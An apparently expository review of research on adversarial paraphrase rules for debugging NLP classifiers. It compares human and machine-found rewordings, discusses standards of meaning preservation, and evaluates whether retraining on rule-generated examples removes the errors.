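On about a third of the comparisons, either the person or the SEA succeeded and the other failed. The two agreed more often than chance would predict. Both succeeded on 18% of the image questions, compared with the roughly 12% expected if their successes were unrelated. Some questions are probably so fragile that almost any rewording changes the model's answer.

People made much larger edits than the program did. Ribeiro and colleagues measured the edits by character edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sentence into the other. The program's adversaries averaged 6.2 for image questions and 9.0 for sentiment, while people's averaged 18.1 and 43.3.

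The workers missed some tiny edits. None of them found that the three-character edit from "Where are the men?" to "Where are the males?" changes the answer, or that a model that could handle "What kind of meat is on the boy's plate?" fails when "kind" is changed to "sort". People asked to reword a sentence apparently tend to make larger changes. One worker turned a review calling a movie "a huge disappointment" into one saying it "did not deliver what I hoped".

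Round-trip translation seldom produces rewrites like that one, and it can't use the photograph as people did. But small edits are more useful for debugging, because when a person changes 43 characters and the prediction flips, it isn't clear which change was responsible.

Workers in a later experiment had a similar success rate against a much stronger classifier. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowd workers to change individual words in movie reviews until a RoBERTa model with 93.8% accuracy got the sentiment wrong. The screen highlighted the words that mattered most to the model. The workers fooled the model on 48.8% of 170 reviews, but independent raters judged that only 58% of those reviews kept their original sentiment. The workers therefore fooled the model while keeping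 the sentiment on roughly 28% of the reviews. This is close to the 25% from 2018, though keeping the sentiment is an easier standard than keeping the meaning.

Programs did better in that test if they could query the model freely. TextFooler, which replaces influential words with similar ones, changed the model's prediction on 99.4% of the reviews, and 93% of those reviews kept their sentiment. It needed about 515 queries per valid success, compared with about 11 for a person. Mozes and colleagues warn that comparing the success rates may mislead, because people can't be asked to make thousands of attempts. People took 111 minutes on average for four reviews.

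Even when people and machines work under equal limits, which does better depends on the task. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gave people and a language model the same instructions and at most ten attempts to reword statements so that a lie-detecting classifier would change its verdict. People succeeded about half the time, whether the original statement was true or false. The language model succeeded about nine times in ten on false statements and almost never on true ones. A tie like the one in 2018 may therefore hide large differences between kinds of sentences.

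### Experts against mined rules

The second 2018 experiment is more relevant for developers, because it tested whether people can find faults that affect many inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or NLP. They could browse the validation data, reword examples to see the model's new predictions, and write search-and-replace rules with or without part-of-speech tags. The screen immediately showed how many mistakes a rule caused and listed the affected sentences, so participants could check that the meaning hadn't changed.

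Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants to cause as many mistakes as possible using only rules that preserved meaning. Participants could try any number of rules and submit their best ones, up to ten. They were told they could finish each task in about 15 minutes, though some took longer and others stopped early.

The same people then reviewed 20 mined rules per task and accepted those they thought preserved meaning. They accepted most of the sentiment rules but fewer than half of the image rules. Only the first ten accepted rules counted, to match the limit on the rules they wrote themselves. The score for each set of rules was its combined flip rate.

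| | Image questions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped by the experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Flipped by the mined rules they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent reviewing mined rules | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The mined rules caused 4.7 times as many mistakes as the experts' rules on image questions and 3.3 times as many on sentiment. These ratios appear as "four times" in the abstract and "3 to 4 times" in the introduction.

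As a rough estimate from the combined figures, the experts found only a small part of the failures that the mined rules exposed, working for a quarter of an hour. On image questions, the experts' rules and the mined rules would flip 17.2% of predictions if they never flipped the same one, but together they flip 15.7%, so the overlap is 1.5%. That is half of what the experts' rules flipped but only about a tenth of what the mined rules flipped. On sentiment, the overlap is 1.7%, or about a sixth of the mined rules' total. But a developer who relied on mining alone would have missed half of the experts' flips.

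Reviewing rules was also faster than writing them. It took about 30 seconds per image rule and 16 seconds per sentiment rule, since sentiment rules had fewer part-of-speech tags to consider. Per minute of expert time, the mined rules produced about eight times as many mistakes as handwritten ones on both tasks. This comparison excludes the computing time for mining and the work of setting up the translation models, which a team testing a single model once would have to count.

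### Is "four times" a fair figure?

The program's selection step favours rules that flip many predictions in the validation data, which is almost exactly what the score measures on the same data. The experts could see their own counts, so they were also tuning their rules to the score. But a person can try perhaps a few dozen rules in 15 minutes, while the program tests every candidate that its paraphrases suggest. Some of its lead must come from choosing among many more rules.

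The comparison is still useful because the tool is meant to search more widely than a person can, but the figure doesn't reflect how serious a fault is. A rule that flips the model's answers to 300 trivial questions scores higher than one that exposes a rare but serious fault, so an expert who is good at finding serious faults would get little credit.

The experts may also have had poor feedback. Ribeiro and colleagues say that the screen reported mistakes on the validation data, but Nie writes that the experts saw how many out of 100 examples a rule affected. If Nie is right, the experts would typically have seen only one mistake from a rule that flips 1% of predictions, and would have struggled to tell a good rule from one that did well by chance. Most of the mined rules printed in the paper flip between 1% and 4% of predictions.

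Nie also remarks that, strictly speaking, the experts should have been linguistics students. Linguists would probably have thought of more ways to reword a question, and might have been more comfortable with part-of-speech tags, which only 50% of the participants tried on image questions and 36% on sentiment. Without tags, a person has to write separate rules for "What color", "What kind" and "What type", and each uses up one of the ten places. But knowing English grammar isn't enough to know where a particular model is weak, and most people who debug such models have the same training as these participants. In Mozes and colleagues' experiment, academic researchers with NLP experience flipped fewer reviews than the crowd workers did, so more expertise may not help much with this kind of search.

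The short session and the lack of guidance are more serious objections. Nobody measured how the experts' totals grew with time, so it is unknown whether an hour would have brought them to 5% or 12%. The CheckList study gives some idea of how much guidance matters. In it, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 NLP practitioners two hours to test a BERT model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. The six who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Six others received short descriptions of abilities to test, such as handling synonyms or negation, and found 5.5. The last six also had tools for generating many test sentences from a template and found 6.2.

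Most of the gain came from the list of things to try. The 2018 experts had a good interface but no such list, and a one-line suggestion to try contractions, spelling variants and changes of tense might have narrowed the gap. The groups were small. The practitioners also rated the severity of their own bugs, although another person's ratings gave nearly the same totals.

People with guidance can also find faults that no paraphrase would reveal. In a five-hour CheckList session, the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment service wrote tests for hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and for indirect complaints such as "I wish it was good". They found many bugs they hadn't known about in a product they had already tested heavily.

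In the most successful later method, as in the 2018 experiments, a program proposed candidates and a person judged them. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, a tool that had GPT-3 suggest test sentences, ran them through the model under test and showed the user the most likely failures. Ten people with a background in machine learning and NLP used AdaTest and CheckList in eight-minute tasks, in random order. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, and found fewer with it in only one of 80 pairings of person and task.

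That ratio is close to the 2018 ratio, but it isn't independent support, because Marco Tulio Ribeiro is an author of all three studies and each tested his own team's tool. The 2022 paper lists the older method among approaches "severely restricted to specific kinds of problems", since it detects only oversensitivity.

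## Do the rules preserve meaning?

In Ribeiro and colleagues' main comparison, mined rules caused three to five times as many mistakes as handwritten ones. The comparison includes only the rules that experts accepted as preserving meaning, so if the experts were too lenient, some of those "mistakes" were reasonable changes of answer. Judging whether they were too lenient requires a standard for sameness of meaning, and researchers use at least three.

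### Three standards of equivalence

The strictest standard is synonymy, which requires two sentences to mean the same thing in every context. Almost no pair meets it. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) explains that a strict logical definition of paraphrase requires identical meaning, but linguists mostly accept approximate equivalence. The paper calls the approximate cases quasi-paraphrases. For example, "their buses seat 40 students each" and "their buses cram in 40 students each" report the same fact, but the second also conveys a low opinion of the buses.

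Another standard is readers' agreement, which treats two sentences as equivalent if people say they are. It is a practical substitute for a precise definition of meaning, which, as Nie's reading group remarked, nobody has. But the result depends on how researchers word the question. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, criticise earlier studies, including the 2018 one, for asking people to rate the "similarity" of two sentences. People may call sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

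Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Sentences altered by the word-swapping program TextFooler averaged 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4. Their criticism of similarity ratings only partly applies to the 2018 work. Its crowd workers did rate similarity, but the top rating was labelled "exactly the same meaning", and the experts who reviewed the rules had instructions to accept only semantic equivalence.

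The third standard, label preservation, requires only that the correct output for a particular task stay the same. This is usually easier to meet than synonymy. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet changes the facts but not the sentiment. Occasionally it is harder. Morris and colleagues imagine a program that classifies passages as Modern or Early Modern English, for which replacing "why" with "wherefore" would keep a passage's meaning but change its correct label.

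### How often did the experts disagree with the filter?

Each expert reviewed 20 mined rules per task. On average they accepted 17.32 of the sentiment rules but only 8.69 of the image rules, rejecting 13% and 57% respectively. All of these rules had already passed the automatic filter, which kept a rule only if at least 90% of its outputs counted as equivalent.

The filter counts sentences, while an expert judges a whole rule and may reasonably reject it because one output in ten is bad. The 57% rejection rate therefore doesn't mean that 57% of the rewritten questions were faulty. The rerun after each rejection may also have raised the rate, because an expert who rejected one preposition rule could be shown a slightly different version of it next. Still, at least two of the three rejected rules that Ribeiro and colleagues print look bad on far more than a tenth of the questions they would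 change.

The experts also disagreed with one another about the image rules. Only four had the approval of at least 20 of the 26 experts, compared with 16 sentiment rules. Experts accepted 8.69 image rules on average, so at least 4.69 of those lacked such broad support. Some may have fallen short only because fewer than 20 experts saw them, since each expert's rejections changed the rest of the list. But the contrast with sentiment is large, and it suggests that experts agreed much less about which rules preserved the meaning of image questions.

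This is probably because small words matter more to the meaning of a question. Changing "on" to "in" can change what someone is asking about, whereas a film review will usually keep its sentiment. The experts may even have unintentionally judged the reviews by whether the label stayed the same. Their instructions required the same meaning, yet at least 20 of them accepted a rule that changes the tense.

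### What went wrong with the rejected rules?

The rule **on → in** turns "What is on?" into "What is in?", and the model's answer changes from "Lights" to "The television". The original question apparently asks which devices are switched on and the new one doesn't, so changing the answer isn't a mistake. In the other printed example, "What is on the background?" becomes "What is in the background?", which is better English, and the answer changes from "A building" to "Mountains". This looks like a real fault in the model, but rejecting the whole rule discarded it along with the rule's bad outputs.

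The translation step is probably why the scorer is too lenient with changed prepositions. Portuguese "em" can mean "in", "on" or "at", so a round trip through it can lose the difference. French often distinguishes them, but the program averages the probabilities from the two languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Portuguese gives "on" and "in" a probability of 0.4 each, while French gives "on" 0.9 and "in" 0.01. The averages are 0.65 and 0.205. If the other words are unaffected, the semantic score is 0.205 / 0.65, or about 0.32. That is nearly 400 times the threshold, so Portuguese alone is enough to let the swap through.

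Preposition swaps preserve meaning in some contexts. Bhagat and Hovy list them among ordinary function-word changes, with "results of the competition" and "results for the competition" as an example. But a rule that matches only the word "on" applies the swap regardless of context.

The rule VBP → is produces "Where is the water bottles?", which is obviously ungrammatical but keeps the original meaning. A person would still point to the table, but the model changed its answer from "Table" to "Vending machine". Judged by label preservation, this is a fault in the model, and a developer whose users include learners of English might want to know about it.

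*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes a six-level scale that would have kept such cases separate. A pair scores 5 if the meaning is essentially equal and both sentences are well formed, 4 if the meaning is equal but some wording is unnatural, and 3 if only the key information is the same. The water bottles example would score 4, whereas a yes-or-no judgment groups it with questions that have an entirely different meaning.

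The experts were still right to reject the rule as a whole, because the tag VBP also covers "do" and "have". The rule would turn "What do the signs say?" into "What is the signs say?". The scorer's bias towards common words may have let the rule through, since few English verbs are more common than "is".

The rule **VERB on → VERB** deletes the preposition. "What are the planes parked on?" becomes "What are the planes parked?", which isn't a sensible question, and the answer changes from "Concrete" to "landing strip". "What is on the background?" becomes "What is the background?", which is grammatical but asks something different. Deletions may pass because the score doesn't correct for length, and a shorter sentence has fewer probabilities to multiply.

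All three rules could also have passed the filter if their patterns were uncommon and the filter averaged over the whole dataset, which is how Nie reads the formula.

Experts rejected more than half of the method's output on one of its two tasks. The claim that the 2018 rules preserve meaning therefore depends on human review, and flip rates for unreviewed rules deserve much less trust. Morris and colleagues are too generous when they group the rules with attacks that use paraphrases and write that "by definition, paraphrases preserve semantics".

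### The accepted rules, one by one

The rules that passed review, and those that appear in the paper unreviewed, vary a good deal in how much they change.

| Rule | Same meaning in every context? | Did experts accept it? | Same correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is → What's | yes | yes, in a broader form | yes |
| ? → ?? | only if tone doesn't count | never asked | yes |
| What NOUN → Which NOUN | no | yes | nearly always |
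| is → was | no | yes | usually, in film reviews |
| DET NOUN is → it is | no | yes | usually, in film reviews |

The rule What is → What's clearly preserves meaning, since the contraction stands for the same two words and is only a little less formal. When it changes the reading model's answer about the NASUWT, the error is entirely the model's. The experts also approved a wider version, WP VBZ → WP's, which covers "who" as well. It preserves meaning a little less reliably because it contracts verbs other than "is" and "has".

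The rule **? → ??** keeps the request for information the same but makes it sound impatient or incredulous. Bhagat and Hovy deliberately ignore differences that come from the speaker's attitude. No readers in the 2018 study judged this rule or the reading model's "So what" and "And what" rules, because the experts reviewed only image and sentiment rules. Most people would probably accept it. The length of the Rhine doesn't depend on the punctuation of the question, so a changed answer is the model's error. But in a program that sorts customer messages by how annoyed the writer is, a second question mark would be evidence of annoyance, and a changed prediction might be correct.

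**What NOUN → Which NOUN** adds the suggestion that the answer comes from a known set of options. "What books do you like?" is an open question, while "Which books do you like?" implies a choice among particular books. The change can also turn a rhetorical question into a literal one. "What doctor would prescribe that?" expresses disbelief, while "Which doctor would prescribe that?" is a request for a name.

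This objection mostly doesn't apply to the image task, because the model chooses from the four answers it is given. "Which color is the jet?" may sound slightly off, but gray is still the right choice, so "White" is the model's error. The reading examples are also fair, since the answer is coal however one asks about the resource mined in the Newcastle area.

**is → was** is the accepted rule least certain to preserve meaning. "Ray Charles was legendary" may suggest that he has died or is no longer legendary. Bhagat and Hovy count a change of tense as a quasi-paraphrase, as in "Pat loved Chris" and "Pat loves Chris", but warn that it is often less accurate than other kinds. They had two annotators judge whether ten sentence pairs for each of their 25 kinds of change were paraphrases. The annotators accepted tense changes 70% of the time, compared with 95% for synonyms and 85% for function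 words. The gap between 70% and 85% is only three of the 20 judgements per kind. The annotators' agreement was moderate, at 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For the film reviews, the label usually stays the same. Both versions of the Ray Charles sentence praise him, and "It was a really good show to watch" is how most people would write about a show they have finished. The model should not classify either sentence as negative. A small drop in its confidence would be defensible, though, because past-tense praise can hint at a decline.

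The same change of tense is wrong for other tasks. In CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues tested models that decide whether two questions are duplicates, and treated "Is Jordan Perry an advisor?" and "Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor?" as different questions. BERT failed to distinguish such pairs 61.8% of the time and RoBERTa 96.8%. In question answering, replacing "Who is the president?" with "Who was the president?" changes the answer.

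The rule **DET NOUN is → it is** loses the referent. When it turns "The movie is terrible" into "It is terrible", a reader who sees only the new sentence doesn't know what is terrible. Bhagat and Hovy say that replacing a pronoun with the noun it stands for often preserves meaning very strictly, though their annotators accepted only 70% of such changes. In their example, "Pat likes Chris, because she is smart", the sentence itself names Chris, whereas the 2018 rule removes the only mention of the noun.

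When a rule replaces a noun with "it", the surrounding sentences in a full review would often make the noun clear. A classifier that sees only one sentence lacks that context, but "terrible" and "atrocious" are still negative, so the flips printed in the paper are model errors. Replacing other nouns can change the sentiment. "The villain is repulsive" may compliment an actor, whereas "It is repulsive" condemns the film, so a model that switched from positive to negative there would be correct.

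The simpler swaps are less likely to change the meaning. "Colour" and "color" are the same word, and "movie" and "film" are interchangeable in nearly any review.

### Is an unchanged label enough?

Four of the five rules don't strictly preserve meaning, at least if tone counts, yet most of the prediction flips they cause are real faults. This supports the view that developers only need rules to preserve the correct label. A model that calls "Ray Charles was legendary" negative is wrong about that sentence, whether or not the change of tense alters its meaning. Requiring full synonymy would rule out useful tests, including the place-name swaps that exposed faults in Google's sentiment service. Ribeiro and colleagues had adopted the label-preservation standard by 2020, when they defined CheckList's invariance tests as applying "label-preserving perturbations".

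Checking whether an edit preserves meaning still relies on human readers, and careless edits often change the label. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a paraphrasing model trained further to fool a classifier, and a small human check of the results on financial text. The original label still fitted 59% of the model's adversarial sentences and 50% of those from a rival method. Before the extra training, the model's paraphrases kept the label every time but fooled the classifier far less often. According to the paper, such rates vary widely between studies, partly because evaluators differ in strictness and get different instructions.

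*TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, calls label preservation "a narrow aspect of total semantic preservation" and notes that stricter checks often give much lower rates. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed, on average, that its edits preserved meaning, and they added a grammar checker. Its success rate against BERT then fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on one set of film reviews, and by similar amounts on four other datasets. Most of the apparent fragility had come from edits that a careful reader would not accept. TextFooler chooses word swaps separately for each sentence, so these figures don't transfer to the 2018 rules, but stricter checks would probably lower the rules' success rate too.

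The main objection to relying on labels is that if a rule sometimes changes the correct answer, developers who use it to generate extra training examples with the old labels will get some wrong labels. Michel and colleagues saw a similar problem in translation models. They trained one model only on sentences in which an attack had replaced three words without regard to meaning, and another only on sentences with scrambled letters inside words, which people can usually still read. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a human reference. From Czech to English, the ordinary model scored 44.21, the one trained on scrambled letters 43.74, and the one trained on unrestricted replacements 41.38. They think the loss probably came from pairing altered sentences with translations that no longer fitted them. The loss mostly disappeared when they also trained the model on the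 original sentences.

Even with correct labels, a model can learn to ignore a difference that matters in sentences outside the training set. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested for this in *Balanced Adversarial Training* by training BERT and RoBERTa to tolerate synonyms when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. During training, a program randomly replaced words with near neighbours in a numerical representation of word meaning, without changing the labels.

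The training reduced the models' oversensitivity, making them much harder to mislead with synonyms. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11% for BERT and from about 31% to 10% for RoBERTa. But the training also increased overstability, so the models became worse at noticing when a word had changed to its opposite. Attacks that swapped in one antonym, and succeeded if the model kept its answer, worked 63% of the time against BERT and 67% against RoBERTa, up from 56% for both. Accuracy on ordinary sentences didn't reveal the problem.

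This training altered many words at once, and the near neighbours included poor synonyms, so training on a handful of reviewed rules should do less harm. Chen and colleagues also found a remedy, which was to train the model to pull a sentence's internal representation towards its synonym version and away from its antonym version. For BERT, one variant cut the success of antonym attacks from about 57% to 34% and of synonym attacks from about 37% to 26%. This protected less against synonym attacks than the earlier training did, but it no longer made the model worse at noticing opposites.

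Some rules are riskier than others. Training a model to treat "What's" and "What is" as equivalent does no harm, because no task in these experiments depends on the difference. Training a sentiment model to treat "is" and "was" as equivalent could cause errors when tense matters. In CheckList, sentences such as "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" should be classified as positive because the present opinion prevails. Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's services got between 37% and 42% of such sentences wrong, BERT 18.8% and RoBERTa 11.0%. Nobody has tested whether training on the tense rule increases these error rates, but it encourages a model to ignore tense, one of the cues it needs.

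A rule like is → was can therefore be suitable for testing a model but not for training it. For testing, the correct label only has to stay the same in the sentences where the prediction flips, and a person can check those. For training, the label has to stay the same in every sentence the rule rewrites, and the model must never need the distinction that the rule erases. In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues asked experts only whether each rule preserved meaning, and they used the answers for both testing and training.

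## Did retraining on rule-generated examples fix the failures?

Retraining removed most of the mistakes that the accepted rules caused in the image and sentiment models, even on sentences the models had not trained on. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the retrained models only with the rules used for retraining, so it is unknown whether retraining helped with other rewordings.

### The 2018 experiment

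Ribeiro and colleagues took the 4 image rules and 16 sentiment rules that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted. They applied these rules to the training data, kept the original labels on the rewritten copies, and retrained each model on both the originals and the copies. For example, the image model now trained on questions with "colour" as well as "color", and on questions that begin with "Which".

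The repair was tested on a sensitivity dataset, made by applying the same rules to validation examples that the model had got right. A model unaffected by the edits would have an error rate of 0% on it. Error was also measured on ordinary validation data, in case retraining had made the model worse there.

| | Image, before | Image, after | Sentiment, before | Sentiment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
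| Error on the sensitivity dataset | 12.6% | 1.4% | 12.6% | 3.4% |
| Error on ordinary validation data | 44.4% | 45.7% | 22.1% | 21.3% |

Retraining therefore removed 89% of the sensitivity errors on image questions and 73% on sentiment.

The paper doesn't say whether the retrained model was tested on the questions the original model got right or on those it got right itself. The second is more likely, because two separately trained networks seldom get exactly the same questions right, and an error of 1.4% is too low to include many such disagreements. If so, the error doesn't count questions that the retrained model gets wrong in both wordings.

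Combining the table's two rows gives an estimate of how often each model answers correctly in both wordings. If the rewritten questions are typical of the rest, the original image model did so for about 48.6% of questions (55.6% × 0.874), and the retrained model for about 53.5% (54.3% × 0.986). For sentiment, the same calculation gives a rise from 68% to 76%. Both models improved, but by less than the drop from 12.6% to 1.4% might suggest.

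Ribeiro and colleagues call the changes in validation error statistically insignificant and attribute them to random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set a network's starting point. The error rose on one task and fell on the other, which fits that explanation. But a 1.3-point rise on 28,020 image questions is about 360 extra mistakes, too many to attribute to a small test set. The explanation depends on how much the error varies between seeds, which the paper doesn't report.

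### Why the copies work

The sentiment classifier, fastText, illustrates how the repair could work, since it mostly adds up a fixed weight for each word. Suppose, with invented counts, that "film" appears in 300 positive and 200 negative training sentences, and "movie" in 200 positive and 300 negative ones. The classifier would learn a positive weight for "film" and a negative one for "movie".

| Training data | Share of "film" sentences that are positive | Share of "movie" sentences that are positive |
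|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 60% | 40% |
| Originals plus copies from movie → film | 50% | 40% |
| Originals plus copies from both rules | 50% | 50% |

The experts accepted both the rule that replaces "film" with "movie" and the rule that does the reverse. When both are used, every training sentence containing one word has a copy with the other word and the same label, so the classifier can no longer learn from the training data to favor either word. When only one is used, the copies balance the word that the rule inserts but not the word it replaces, and half the gap remains.

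The paper lists the rule is → was but no rule in the opposite direction. If there was none, "was" gained a balanced set of sentences while "is" kept whatever leaning it had. That may be why 3.4% of the rewritten sentiment sentences still caused mistakes, but this is a guess, because Ribeiro and colleagues don't break down the remaining errors by rule.

### The same rules in training and testing

The validation sentences were new to the models, which rules out memorising sentences, but the edits were the same ones used in training. Training on "colour" teaches the image model about that one word and probably doesn't help it with "grey", another spelling that American crowd workers would rarely type.

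Ribeiro and colleagues could have tested whether retraining helped beyond the rules it covered by holding out rules. With 16 accepted sentiment rules, they could have retrained on 15, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each rule. They would have had to leave out near-opposites, such as movie → film and film → movie, together. Fewer errors on the held-out rules would suggest that the model had become less sensitive to wording in general. If errors did not fall, retraining would have fixed only the rules it covered.

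"Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models" also doesn't report mining new rules from the repaired models. The same program could have done this without changes, and a second review could have been as quick as the first. A second search would have shown whether new rules could still flip a tenth of the predictions.

BiDAF, the paragraph-reading model, was not retrained. Experts hadn't reviewed any rules for it, so there were no accepted rules to generate training examples from. It is therefore unknown whether retraining would have fixed the oddest failure, which a second question mark triggers.

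### Paraphrases beyond a fixed list of rules

A year later, Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, did retrain BiDAF on paraphrased questions, along with BERT and another reading network, DrQA. They paraphrased SQuAD's development questions with a neural network that rewrites a question around a suggested word or phrase, taking the suggestions from a large paraphrase database. Two crowd workers judged each of 3,000 outputs, and Gan and Ng kept a paraphrase only if both agreed that it meant the same as the original. This left 1,062 paraphrases, at most one per question.

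These edits are mild. In one example, "What was happening to subscriber numbers" becomes "What was going on with subscriber numbers", and the predicted answer changes from "flattened" to "growth". Gan and Ng made their questions without querying the reading models, whereas the 2018 program searches for edits that cause mistakes. Gan and Ng's test is therefore a better guide to how well a model handles ordinary variation in wording.

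They also wrote 56 harder questions by hand, using words that appear in the passage near a wrong answer. One passage says that Doctor Who episodes "have been televised since 1963" and that the series moved to high definition in 2009. Asked when the programme began being shown in HDTV, the model correctly answers 2009, but it answers 1963 when the question is "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?"

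To fix the failures, the researchers added 25,000 unchecked, machine-made paraphrases of training questions and retrained all three models. They made a separate batch of 25,000 for the harder questions, with suggestions taken from the passage. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test questions | Model | Original wording | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,062 mild | BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 88.62 |
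| 1,062 mild | DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 75.00 |
| 1,062 mild | BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 75.94 |
| 56 hand-written | BERT | 89.31 | 63.18 | 73.85 |
| 56 hand-written | DrQA | 81.02 | 48.94 | 49.86 |
| 56 hand-written | BiDAF | 81.55 | 38.30 | 47.49 |

On the mild questions, retraining recovered 73% of BiDAF's loss, 38% of DrQA's and 31% of BERT's. BERT's gain was only 11 more exactly correct answers out of 1,062. This could easily be luck, because it is smaller than the 1.3-point change that Ribeiro and colleagues attributed to seeds, and Gan and Ng report no repeated runs. Luck is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, since all three models improved.

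The hand-written set has only 56 questions, so each one is worth 1.8 points of exact-match accuracy. After retraining, BERT answered 39 correctly instead of 32, BiDAF 22 instead of 17, and DrQA 23 instead of 22. This set is still the better test of whether the improvement generalizes, because people wrote its questions and a network wrote the training copies. In the mild test, the same network wrote both. But the training copies for the hand-written set imitated its main technique of borrowing words from the passage, so even there the models had trained on similar questions.

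Retraining slightly lowered F1 on SQuAD's ordinary development questions, by 0.1 to 0.5 points with the batch of mild paraphrases and by 0.5 to 1.3 points with the batch that used words from the passage. F1 fell in all six comparisons, which would not usually happen from differences in random seeds alone.

Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*, used the 2018 method more directly. They paraphrased questions through French and Portuguese, ranked the paraphrases by the 2018 semantic score, and kept the best one for each question without generalising it into a rule. Four people checked 100 of the paraphrases and, on average, judged 84% similar in meaning to the original.

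Their image model answered 63.32% of ordinary questions correctly but only 54.03% of paraphrased ones. After retraining, these figures rose to 65.16% and 63.18%, so the gap shrank from 9.3 points to 2.0. In the two earlier studies of question answering, accuracy on ordinary questions fell after retraining.

Tang and colleagues also counted how often a paraphrase changed the answer at all, including from wrong to right. The share fell from 36.72% to 18.8%, so almost one answer in five still depended on the wording. This hardly affected accuracy because many of the changes cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

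The paraphrases account for only part of the gain, because the model also trained on image data slightly altered to mislead it. Accuracy on ordinary questions reached 65.05% with the altered images alone and 64.69% with the paraphrases alone. Tang and colleagues don't report how the paraphrase-only model did on paraphrased questions, which would be the most relevant result for the 2018 repair. Again, the same generator produced both the training and the test questions.

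Retraining on cruder copies, made by inserting, deleting or swapping words at random, lowered accuracy on ordinary questions to 62.73%. Many questions are too short to remain usable after such edits, and some edits change the meaning while the copy keeps the old answer.

### Why some faults are easy to repair

How much a model improves with retraining can help diagnose why it failed. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took models that did badly on specially built test sets, trained them further on a few examples of the same kind, and then tested them on both the special and the ordinary test sets.

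If retraining closes the gap without hurting performance on ordinary data, the original training data probably lacked something the model could easily have learned. If nothing changes, the model itself is probably the problem. Sometimes the model improves on the rule-generated examples but gets worse on ordinary data, which suggests that the two sets conflict or that the rule-generated examples contain a shortcut the model can use.

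Retraining fixed some failures much better than others. Two of the test sets were for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and added an empty phrase such as "and true is true" to the second sentence. One model closed over 90% of the performance gap after training on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of its original training data. Further training on misspellings barely helped, even when the network could also read the letters of each word.

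On a third set, about numbers, retraining on 100 examples closed the whole gap for one model but damaged its ordinary performance. The model had barely learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules, based on whether "more than" or "less than" appears, label about 82% of that set correctly.

By this reasoning, the 2018 image rules look like the first case. The errors nearly vanished and validation accuracy barely moved, so the model could handle "Which" and "colour" but had lacked examples. This supports Ribeiro and colleagues' explanation, which they had not tested directly, that such wordings were missing from the training data. The evidence applies only to the four rules as a group, since the retraining added them all together. It would be stronger if a hundred copied examples had been enough, but they copied the whole training set and tried no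 smaller amounts.

BiDAF's results are a reason not to read too much into a quick repair. Training it on 400 of Jia and Liang's passages with an added false statement closed more than 60% of the gap, but its score on ordinary SQuAD questions dropped by 7%. Liu and colleagues think the model exploited the position of the added sentence, which always came last. Jia and Liang had found the same problem in a model they retrained. The 2018 sensitivity dataset could also reward a shortcut, because every example in it follows one of the patterns in the training copies.

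### Kinds of edit left out of training

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) ran the held-out test in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, though not with the 2018 rules. They used CheckList's tests for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. These tests are grouped into kinds, such as typos in the question or changes of people's names, and the kinds are grouped into broader classes, such as robustness or negation. The researchers left out one kind at a time, trained BERT models on the rest, and evaluated them on the missing kind. They then did the same with whole classes.

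Their score is the harmonic mean of the average pass rate on the tests and accuracy on ordinary data, so a model must do well on both to score highly. The table gives results for plain training on a mixture of ordinary examples and tests.

| | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| Tests added, scored on the kinds in training | 94.2 | 94.0 | 91.4 |
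| Tests added, scored on a kind left out | 91.0 | 77.9 | 66.5 |
| Tests added, scored on a class left out | 80.1 | 72.6 | 64.4 |

The second row corresponds to the 2018 experiment, which tested familiar kinds of edit in new sentences, and its gains are similarly large. In the third row, sentiment keeps nearly all of its gain, duplicate questions keep about a sixth, and reading does slightly worse than with no added tests. Luz de Araujo and Roth also tried seven techniques for helping models generalise, each under three training schedules. On reading, only a third of the combinations improved significantly on kinds of edit left out of training, and none did on classes left out.

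CheckList's kinds of test differ from one another more than the 2018 rules do, since some reverse the correct answer and others preserve it. Among the rules, a repair for "What's" might well help with "Who's". But the sentiment result also calls for caution, because kinds within a class resemble each other, and the score fell from 91.0 to 80.1 when the whole class was left out.

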